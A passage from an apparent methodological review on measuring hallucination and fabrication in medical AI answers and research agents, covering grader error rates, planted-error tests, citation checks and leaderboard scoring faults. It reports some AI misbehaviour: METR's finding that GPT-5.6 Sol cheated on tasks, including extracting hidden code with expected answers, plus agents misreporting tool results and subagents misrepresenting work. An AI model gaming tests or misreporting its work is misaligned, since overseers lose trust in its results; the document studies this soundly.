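Neither instruction gives the true rate. The sceptical one suits finding errors that are hard to dispute, while the inclusive one is closer to capturing what a careful doctor might correct before signing. The standard also matters when graders judge only whether a statement has support. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were counted as supported.

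The rule for resolving disagreements between graders also changes the measured rate. Both models upheld 423 of the 5,898 candidates. They disagreed on another 812, and GPT-5.4 upheld 195 of those. Fox and colleagues would have upheld 7% of the candidates if they had required both models to uphold each one, and 21% if they had required only one. With their tiebreak, they upheld 10%.

### What the clinicians confirmed

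Two clinicians checked small samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. Fox, a physician and the lead author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld candidates (95% confidence interval 77% to 99%). The other clinician, who had no other part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12 (95% confidence interval 76% to 100%).

The clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them to be genuine errors. The panel may therefore have rejected many real errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they judged, so they may have tended to agree with any error pointed out to them, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Including lines known to be correct but falsely flagged as errors would separate the two explanations, because a clinician who accepted those as well would be too agreeable.

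Fox is affiliated with Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, and the study took place there. The company has an interest in persuading hospitals that error rates need careful measurement. It did not test its own products, and it released the prompts and individual verdicts, so outsiders can check much of the work. But they cannot reproduce the results for each scribe, because Fox and colleagues did not name the scribes or publish the full notes.

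### Errors that a first reading misses

The scribe audit varied the standard that graders applied to a fixed list of candidates. Grader effort affects whether an error gets onto such a list. Cecil and Freedman studied this in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), using chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They divided each answer into sections, about eight on average. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers read the sections first, and GPT-5 then searched them for errors.

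Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections for a second review, nearly all because the first readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts found an error in 84% of these sections. A separate group of fact-checkers reviewed them against published sources.

A first reader caught only 21% of the errors when judged against the experts' decisions, while GPT-5 caught 71%. Against the fact-checkers' decisions, the first reader caught 20% and GPT-5 caught 80%. Some of the missed errors were not trivial, since the experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements. In 12% of their judgements, the experts said they needed to do more research before deciding. A grader who lacked the time or a search engine would have to guess in those cases.

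A thorough search can therefore raise a published rate several times over. Suppose 40 of 100 sections contain an error. A first reader who catches 21% of them, and is right 87% of the time when reporting an error, will report errors in about 10 sections. GPT-5, which catches 71% and is right 90% of the time, will report errors in about 32.

The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewed sections were not a random sample. Errors that both the readers and GPT-5 missed would usually not have reached the experts, so everyone's true detection rate was probably lower. The experts also saw the first readers' and GPT-5's comments, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have influenced them. Some of the supposed misses come from a change in definition, since the first readers did not have to check references, but the later reviewers sometimes counted citation errors and missing information.

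The medical experts did not apply a consistent standard either. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 80% agreement, because the experts found errors in about 89% of the sections. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A reference standard that misses errors can also make a good detector look inaccurate. If Cecil and Freedman had used only the sections on which the first readers agreed, the reference standard would have contained just six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but only 2% of its reports would have counted as correct, compared with 90% after the expert review. Cecil and Freedman found signs of the same problem in MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers with errors marked by experts. Medical experts reviewed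 a subset of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged but MedExpert treated as correct, and found errors in 78% of them. Some of those errors fell outside what MedExpert was designed to measure.

Judging an answer as a whole is even less reliable. Most of the longer answers that the first readers rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section. A study in which doctors give an overall accuracy rating may therefore miss hallucinations that a line-by-line review would find.

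### Planting errors to test the grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Sensitivity is hard to measure if nobody knows where all the hallucinations are, so a researcher can plant errors and count how many the grader finds.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested medical benchmarks that use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek urgent care, and an AI model awards or deducts points for each. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, from 13 types that included wrong doses, invented evidence and missed warnings about dangerous treatments. They then graded the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

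Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered answers to check that the errors mattered. In 80% of the reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was that both answers got the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

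share of pairs in which the original scored higher + ½ × share of ties.

A value of 1 means the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means the scores did not help identify it. The best result was 0.599, on HealthBench, a large set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. If 40% of pairs tied, for example, the original would have scored higher in 40% of pairs and lower in 20%.

The rubrics worked best when they had a criterion for the exact fact that the error changed. They often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to hospital, which a doctor can anticipate when writing the rubric. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were harder to anticipate, which is a serious weakness because the reviewers strongly agreed that those errors could change a patient's care.

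Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but it also caused false alarms. With a criterion for invented evidence, the grader detected 91% of it but also called real studies fabricated, particularly those published after the grader was trained.

Farrow and colleagues then tried a grader that searched for evidence on each claim. They gave it 380 altered answers that had received the same rubric score as the originals. The grader selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the answers and flagged it in 87.5% of those cases, catching about 78% overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been correct. Researchers can use planted errors to measure a grader's sensitivity, but to measure its specificity they need outputs that someone has already checked thoroughly.

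Planted errors can also show which faults a scoring scheme penalises heavily. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), AI models downloaded data, analysed it and wrote a paper, and other models graded the result on 26 criteria. Alexander took one successful project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had seven models grade every copy. Only replacing the real data with simulated data substantially lowered the score.

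This exception probably reflects the rubric, which gave a project zero overall for using simulated data. Other faults could lower the score by only a few points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. When Alexander had a model grade the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. The test used only one project, so it can't reliably measure any grader's sensitivity, but it shows that a project with a serious fault can still score highly.

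Results with planted errors may not apply to errors that models make naturally. A planted error can stand out because it contradicts the rest of the answer. A model that misunderstands a guideline, however, may write several consistent sentences based on the same mistake. Researchers can reduce this problem by copying errors that models have made and rewriting related sentences to match the planted error.

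### False alarms in cardiology

An AI judge, meaning an AI model that grades another model's output, also wrongly labels some claims as hallucinations. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked for these errors by hand. They asked GPT-5.4 160 questions about European heart guidelines without giving it the text. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines, under four search settings. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times.

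GPT-4.1-mini flagged claims as false 606 times. Human auditors classified the flags as follows:

| Result of the audit | Flags |
|---|---|
| Claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| Claim agreed with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| Claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were actual hallucinations. The same claim could appear under several search settings and in several runs, so the 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were hallucinations.

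The 235 verifier errors, which are flagged claims that the auditors considered correct, are less certain than the 284 hallucinations. A practising doctor confirmed the hallucinations, but Masimov and colleagues do not report a similar review of the verifier errors. When they gave GPT-5.4 the flagged claims and the same passages, it confirmed 82% of the hallucinations but rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the auditors had accepted. Either GPT-5.4 and the verifier made the same mistakes or the auditors made some. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it was not a fully independent judge.

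The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five errors. The sample included a disproportionate number of claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. They call this the miss rate, but it does not mean that the verifier missed only 3.2% of the hallucinations. The number it missed depends on how many claims it accepted, which was 14,274:

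| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 284 | about 452 |
| Other claims | 322 | about 13,822 |

On these figures, the verifier caught 284 of about 736 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 39%. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for the accepted claims allows a sensitivity anywhere from 23% to 75%. The specificity was about 98%, but more than half of the flags were false alarms because the verifier checked nearly 20 sound claims for every hallucination.

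False alarms can do harm when a system acts on them. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite each flagged claim, which made some correct claims false. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors among the flagged claims, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers contained any of these errors, but this count excludes hallucinations that the verifier accepted.

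### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its mistakes. The outputs that a grader flags include the hallucinations it catches and the sound outputs it wrongly accuses, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

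Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 13.5% of answers. The true rate is then

(0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 5%.

Out of 1,000 answers, 50 contain hallucinations, and the grader catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound answers, so false alarms account for most of the observed rate of 135 in 1,000.

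These mistakes can make systems look more similar than they are. If a second system has a true rate of 10%, its observed rate with the same grader will be 17%. The second system hallucinates twice as often as the first, but its observed rate is only about a quarter higher.

In the cardiology study, the verifier's false flags and missed hallucinations nearly cancelled out. The verifier flagged 606 of 14,880 claims, or 4.1%, while the table implies that about 4.9% were hallucinations. Masimov and colleagues correctly warn that trusting the verifier would overstate the number of detected hallucinations about twofold. But it would slightly understate the total number, because there were more missed hallucinations than false flags.

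The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the specificity of 0.9 came from testing the grader on 100 sound answers, of which it passed 90. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. The corrected rate is 10% at the upper end of that interval and negative at the lower end, which means the data are compatible with no hallucinations. With 1,000 sound answers, the corrected rate would range from about 2% to 7%, though uncertainty in the sensitivity would widen that range.

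A grader's sensitivity can also change with the material. Fox and colleagues summarise a companion study in which AI judges distinguished altered notes from clean ones well when the alteration added or changed content, but did little better than chance when it removed a fact. Two improved methods caught more of the missing facts in that test, but the researchers had to reset the methods' thresholds before using them on notes from real scribes. A correction based on invented facts in short answers may fail for misrepresented sources in long reports.

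Using several judges does not remove the need for human checks. Suppose that two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, make independent mistakes, and grade answers of which 10% contain hallucinations:

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10.5% |
| Either judge flags the answer | 84% | 17.2% |
| Both judges flag the answer | 36% | 3.8% |

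Accepting a flag from either judge catches more hallucinations but nearly doubles the false alarms. If the judges share training data and blind spots, the gain in sensitivity will be smaller. A second judge may be more useful for deciding what people should check. In the cardiology study, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, compared with 2 of 89 chosen at random from the rest. These counts are small, but reviewing the disputed claims first would have been a good use of the doctor's time.

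### Giving every arm the same scrutiny

If a grader makes errors at the same rates in every arm, the measured difference between arms will usually be smaller than the true difference but in the same direction. If the error rates differ between arms, grading can create a difference between systems that hallucinate equally often. Suppose that two systems each hallucinate in 10% of their answers, and that graders never mark a sound answer as a hallucination. If the graders catch 90% of the first system's hallucinations and 60% of the second's, the observed rates will be 9% and 6%. The second system will appear to hallucinate a third less often because its errors are harder to find or its graders tried less hard.

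The correction recovers the true rate only if the researcher uses a separate sensitivity for each arm. Dividing 9% by 0.9 and 6% by 0.6 gives 10% for both arms. But dividing both by the average sensitivity, 0.75, gives 12% and 8%, so the false difference remains.

Researchers can prevent this by hiding which system wrote each answer and presenting the answers in random order. Otherwise, graders who expect a famous model to do well may search its answers less thoroughly for errors. Graders may still guess the source from the writing, as in the legal trial, so researchers can convert the answers to a common format. They can also ask the graders which system they think wrote each answer. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

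AI judges need similar precautions, especially when a judge is also one of the models being evaluated. In Alexander's experiment, models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did, though Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. The models that gave themselves high scores also tended to give other models high scores, so the 9 points do not measure favouritism alone. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

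Graders who get equal time for each answer may still check some claims less thoroughly than others. If one system makes 10 claims in an answer and another makes 40, a grader with ten minutes per answer has a minute for each of the first system's claims and 15 seconds for each of the second's. Setting a time limit per claim is fairer, but a system that links to its sources will still be quicker to check. Researchers could have an assistant find the cited documents in advance and give graders the same kind of evidence file for every answer. All graders should also use the same databases and search engines, and run a fixed minimum number of searches before they mark a claim as unsupported.

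Two people should independently grade at least a random sample of the answers, including some in which the first grader found no hallucinations. Checking only the flagged answers can reveal claims that were wrongly flagged, but not hallucinations that were missed. The graders should record their verdicts before seeing each other's comments, and a third person should resolve disagreements without knowing which arm the answer came from. Even experienced clinicians may disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Publishing the original verdicts as well as the final ones lets readers see how much the rate depends on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

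To test directly whether graders scrutinised two systems equally, a researcher can insert the same kinds of error into answers from both, mix these with the unaltered answers and compare how many of the planted errors the graders find. With 50 planted errors per arm, it would be easy to detect a difference as large as 90% found in one arm and 60% in the other. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% would require about 200 per arm for an 80% chance of success, yet that difference is enough to turn two true hallucination rates of 10% into observed rates of 9% and 8%.

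## Measuring fabrication in agents and research reports

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, deciding when to search, open a page, run code or write. Deep research agents, which Google, OpenAI and other companies offer, answer a question with a long, heavily cited report. A grader who reads only the report cannot see how the agent arrived at it. Some researchers therefore check the whole trajectory, the record of the agent's plans, searches, tool results and intermediate conclusions.

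### How an early error spreads

In *SoK*, a survey of agents that use retrieval, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a loop around a working memory. The memory starts with the user's question. The agent adds every search result and every conclusion it draws, and uses the contents to choose its next action. If an agent wrongly concludes that a company was founded in 1998, that date stays in the memory alongside the retrieved documents, and the agent may then search for the company's rivals in 1998 and write a paragraph about them.

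Agents can also misreport their tools, for example by describing an experiment that crashed as one that found no effect. And an agent can reach the right answer after a fabricated step, as when it invents a population figure but still names the larger of two cities. Checking answers and checking trajectories can therefore give different results. Here are invented results for 100 runs of an agent:

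| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No fabricated step | 50 | 10 |
| At least one fabricated step | 15 | 25 |

A grader who checks only the answers reports that 35% of the runs failed, while one who checks the trajectories reports fabrication in 40%. The 15 runs in the lower left don't harm a user who needs only the city's name, but they matter to anyone who copies the population figure from the report.

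An agent has more chances to err in a longer task, just as a model does in a longer answer, but it can also correct itself. Suppose each step has an independent 2% chance of introducing a false claim, and the agent corrects four out of five of these claims. Then 8% of its 20-step runs and 33% of its 100-step runs will end with at least one uncorrected false claim. Without the corrections, the figures would be 33% and 87%.

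### DeepHalluBench

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured hallucinations throughout the trajectories of six deep research agents, using their 100-task benchmark, DeepHalluBench. Five of the agents are commercial products that show their progress on a web page instead of supplying a structured log, so the researchers wrote software to reconstruct each trajectory from the page. The reconstructions include only what each company chooses to display. Grok's page does not show its planning, for example, so some of the measures are missing for it.

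An AI model splits the user's question into separate requirements, the agent's plans into single actions, and the agent's summaries and final report into single claims. To check a claim, the software cuts the agent's documents into passages of 15 sentences and picks up to five that seem most relevant. A small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident. Otherwise a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

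The checker first compares a claim in the final report with the documents it cites. If they don't support the claim, the checker searches everything else the agent retrieved, and counts the claim as misattributed if it finds support there or fabricated if it doesn't. It compares an intermediate claim with all the retrieved documents and then with earlier claims that passed, so that it doesn't count a reasonable inference as a fabrication. Fabricated and misattributed claims both count towards the hallucination rate per claim.

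Zhan and colleagues also counted the requirements that each agent neglected and the actions that it based on an earlier hallucination:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both | Neglected requirements | Actions based on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
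| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not available | not available |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the agents have almost the same hallucination rate, but their errors differ. OpenAI's agent fabricated about 50% more claims than Perplexity's and misattributed far fewer. The difference matters because an editor can fix a misattributed claim by finding the right document among those the agent retrieved, but has to research or delete a fabricated one.

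Users would not see these rates in ordinary work. From 322 candidate tasks, the researchers kept the 75 on which two other agents had the highest hallucination scores, then added 25 questions altered to have no answer. They left those two agents out of the final comparison, so no tested agent faced tasks chosen for its own failures. But they used the same checker to select the tasks and grade the results, so tasks on which it tends to raise false alarms were more likely to end up in the benchmark.

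Fifty of the 100 tasks have a definite correct response. The agent should answer 25 of them and reject the other 25, whose questions were altered. Salesforce's agent had the best score on these 50 tasks, 40%, because it rejected 20 of the altered questions. It answered none of the answerable questions correctly. An agent that rejected every question would have scored 50%, higher than all six agents tested.

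### Did one error cause the next?

At most 1.8% of the agents' actions relied on an earlier hallucination. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "domino effect", based on a wider analysis that links a hallucination to any later hallucination it implied, as well as to any action that relied on it. In the Gemini and OpenAI trajectories, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third.

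That share is close to what chance would produce, because an early error has more later errors to be linked to. If errors occurred evenly throughout a trajectory, and each had the same small chance of being linked to any later one, about 56% (5/9) of the source errors would fall in the first third.

Two linked errors may also have a common cause, such as one misleading page that the agent read twice. To find out whether the first error caused the second, a researcher could save the agent's state just after a false claim, make two copies, correct the claim in one, and run the rest of the task several times from each. If the runs from the uncorrected copy had more errors later, the false claim would be responsible for the extra errors.

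### Checking the checker

Zhan and colleagues tested their claim checker on two existing sets of human-labelled claims. It was right on 95.2% of FEVER, whose claims are checked against Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of SciFact-Open, which covers scientific claims. The second figure may better indicate the checker's accuracy on research reports. Its 13% error rate there is large compared with the differences between agents, since four of the agents are within one percentage point of one another.

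No labelled set existed for the other parts of the system, so two annotators audited 20 trajectories from outside the benchmark, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. The annotators worked independently and then settled their disagreements. The researchers used the results to improve the checker's instructions. Over three rounds, the share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. But the annotators apparently audited the same 20 trajectories each time, so part of the improvement may be specific to those trajectories. A final test on new trajectories would have given a better estimate of the remaining error rate.

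Each round took 25 to 50 hours of work, at 10 to 20 seconds per item. That is enough time to see whether a passage mentions a claim, but rarely enough to read the rest of the document. If an expert spent five minutes on each of the 286 claims in an average trajectory, checking one trajectory would take about 24 hours.

### Counting false web addresses

Checking whether a cited web page exists takes much less work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) did this for two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary web search, none of them newer than 2025. A program tried to open every web address in each system's responses to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If an address returned an error, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Addresses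 with a saved copy counted as expired, and those without one as hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the deep research agents' addresses were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The first figure combines two very different agents:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per question | 113.1 | 41.2 |
| Hallucinated addresses | 13.3% | 3.5% |
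| Expected hallucinated addresses per question | 15.0 | 1.4 |

Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the addresses, so it dominates the combined rate:

(113.1 × 13.3% + 41.2 × 3.5%) / (113.1 + 41.2) = 10.7%.

Weighting the two agents equally gives an average of 8.4%. Doing the same for the eight search models raises their rate from 4.8% to 5.7%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.7. The 10.7% figure applies when someone picks an address at random from the whole collection. The 8.4% figure applies when they first pick one of the two agents at random and then pick one of its addresses at random. Someone who has to clean up a report needs the last row of the table, where the agents differ by a factor of ten.

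Neither average supports a general conclusion about deep research agents. The 95% confidence interval for the combined rate is only 10.2% to 11.2%, but it describes the addresses from these two agents and does not account for how other agents might differ. Deep research also had a higher hallucination rate than ordinary search at Google but a lower one at OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated 13.3% of its addresses as a deep research agent and 4.8% with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, while the company's four search models ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%.

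Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the addresses of several real pages into an address that does not exist, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea without access to the companies' systems.

### Fabricated and expired addresses

A broken link does not show that an agent invented it, because real pages disappear. OpenAI's agent and the company's GPT-4o search model had similar shares of broken links, 10.1% and 8.8%. But 65% of the agent's broken links had once worked, while none of the search model's had a saved copy to show that the page had existed. A test that only tried to open the links would have made the two systems look about equally unreliable. A developer can reduce expired links with a fresher search index, but preventing invented ones requires tying each citation to a page the agent has opened.

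The archive test makes mistakes in both directions. A real page that the Wayback Machine never saved counts as hallucinated if it later disappears. This could be unfair to an agent that searches widely, because obscure pages are less likely to have been saved. The test can also miss invented addresses, because Rao and colleagues excluded any address that refused the program's request, since many academic publishers block automated visitors. They opened 383 such addresses from a separate set of questions in a real browser, and 84% were still blocked. An invented article on a working publisher's site could be blocked in the same way. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but counting unsaved real pages as hallucinated raises the rates, and they did not measure by how much.

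How researchers treat a single website can also change a result. In the separate set of questions, 18% of GPT-5.1's links were to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The researchers opened a few by hand, found that they worked and counted all the Reddit links as working, which gave a broken-link rate of 8.5%. Leaving Reddit out would have raised the rate to 10.4%, and counting every Reddit link as broken would have raised it to 26.7%.

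Rao and colleagues also gave three models their link checker as a tool to test and replace their own citations. GPT-5.1's share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6.1% to 0.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 4.9% to 0.8%. This is a useful improvement for little effort, but the researchers scored the corrected citations with the same checker, which tests only whether a page exists. If a model replaced a broken link with a working page on a different subject, the broken-link rate would fall even though the claim would be misgrounded.

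### Experts grading a whole project

At the expensive end, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade complete research papers. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write its own paper. For each question, one of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

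Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of invented results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no case in which the main agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. They found five cases in which subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, had hallucinated or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five before the final draft.

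A count based on the final papers would therefore have missed all five. Having no known fabrications in the papers is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how reliable the double-checking is. Catching five out of five is compatible with a long-run success rate of only about 50%, and the count omits any fabrication that both the agent and the researchers overlooked.

The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built on. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real, but they did not support such a general conclusion. A link checker cannot find this kind of error, and a claim checker might pass it if an earlier step had already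 stated the same conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because this kind of review takes days of work by experts in the exact question. The reviewers may have been harsher than usual, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team published the reviews and the logs of one project so that others can judge. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to many of the same failures.

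AI reviewers would be cheaper, and the agents consulted several. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised. Because both final papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the stricter tools recognise good research or reject everything. Giving the tools an unlabelled mix of the agents' papers and accepted papers by people would help to show which is true.

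### Correct answers by forbidden means

In the invented results for 100 runs, 15 runs reached the right answer after a fabricated step. The agent's success rate is 65% if these runs count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 59% (50 out of 85) if the researcher discards them.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. On some software tasks the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its rules. In one case it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

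| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first row follows METR's usual rule, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

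Cheating of this kind is not hallucination, because the answer the model extracts may be correct. But trajectories with fabricated steps pose the same problem. Researchers can handle it the same way, by choosing a rule before the test and also publishing the results under the alternative rules.

(METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result.)

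### Finding the answer in the output

Even when a task has one correct number, the grader first has to find the agent's answer among code, tables and commentary. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied this problem with LAMBDA, a data analysis agent, on 153 tasks with numerical answers. A human who read the full transcripts judged 72 of the answers correct. Zheng and Hsu compared the human's judgements with those of three automatic graders. The simplest took the last number in the output as the answer. The second took numbers from the passage that best matched the wording of the question. The third was an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, that read the whole output and allowed a slightly larger rounding error.

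| Grader | Correct answers recognised, out of 72 | Resulting error rate, out of 153 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | 19 (26%) | 88% |
| Best-matching passage | 62 (86%) | 59% |
| AI model | 70 (97%) | 54% |
| Human reader | 72 | 53% |

None of the automatic graders accepted a wrong answer, so all their mistakes made the agent look worse than it was. In one task, LAMBDA correctly calculated 4.4 but then added a numbered list of suggestions for further work, which made it hard for a program to tell which number was the answer.

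These results include follow-up prompts. When the software found no number, or too many, it asked LAMBDA to reply with a single number, up to twice. Without the follow-ups, the AI grader would have recognised only 25 of the 72 correct answers. Zheng and Hsu interpret the follow-up as a formatting cue for an answer that the agent already had. That may be right, but in 78 of the 94 tasks where a follow-up worked, the AI grader had found no answer in the earlier output, so LAMBDA may have done some of the work only when asked again. A comparison between two agents is unfair if only one of them gets follow-ups.

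The human judgements are also not fully independent, because one person made them all and could see the automatic grades during the first screening.

A confusing report can have both a low accuracy score and a low hallucination rate. Its accuracy score falls because a grader looking for correct answers counts an answer it cannot find as an error. The hallucination rate can still be low, since a grader looking for false claims cannot flag any that it fails to extract.

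### Faults in the scoring software

Sometimes the grader never runs. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated the scores in two public rankings of agents from the published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose builders include Kirgis and Kapoor. In one of its tests, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated airline customer.

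HAL ran nine models in two versions of this test, one with software written for the airline task and one with its own general-purpose agent software. The general-purpose version scored 13 points lower on the tasks that involved the airline's database. But the test calculates a score only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose version often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. Only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other version, and HAL stored the ungraded conversations as failures.

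When Liu graded the missing conversations by the test's own rules, the general-purpose version's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing useful. On the tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu showed that HAL treated the two versions unequally, but the corrected scores are weak evidence that the agents helped their customers. Comparing databases also cannot reveal false statements to customers, because they do not change reservations.

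A second fault is that the test's software recorded its own actions in the same list as the agent's. To grade a conversation, the software carries out the correct actions itself and compares the results. Liu found the software's actions in 68% of 2,334 stored records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. If such an agent told a customer that it had looked up a booking, a researcher who checked the claim against the record would wrongly conclude that it was true.

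The second ranking, τ²-bench, lets researchers regrade old records with newer software. For four sets of telephone-support records, the new software failed to recognise the type of agent and left out some of the tools needed to reproduce the conversations. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual steps but still produced a final score as normal. Even a correct, publicly announced improvement to the grading of banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

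Liu recommends that researchers report, with each score, the share of runs that reached the grader and the version of the grading software used, and that they label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. Researchers should also publish both the old and new scores whenever they regrade records. These checks take little effort, and the first would have exposed the airline problem immediately. However, the checks also need to be verified. Liu's own first analysis missed the grader's actions in 73 conversations because it looked for them only at the end of each record, and he later published a correction.

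HAL's maintainers reproduced the faults Liu had found in their data and added warnings to the website within five weeks. By early November 2026 they had not changed the archived records, so anyone who downloads them without reading the website will still find the grader's actions listed as the agent's.
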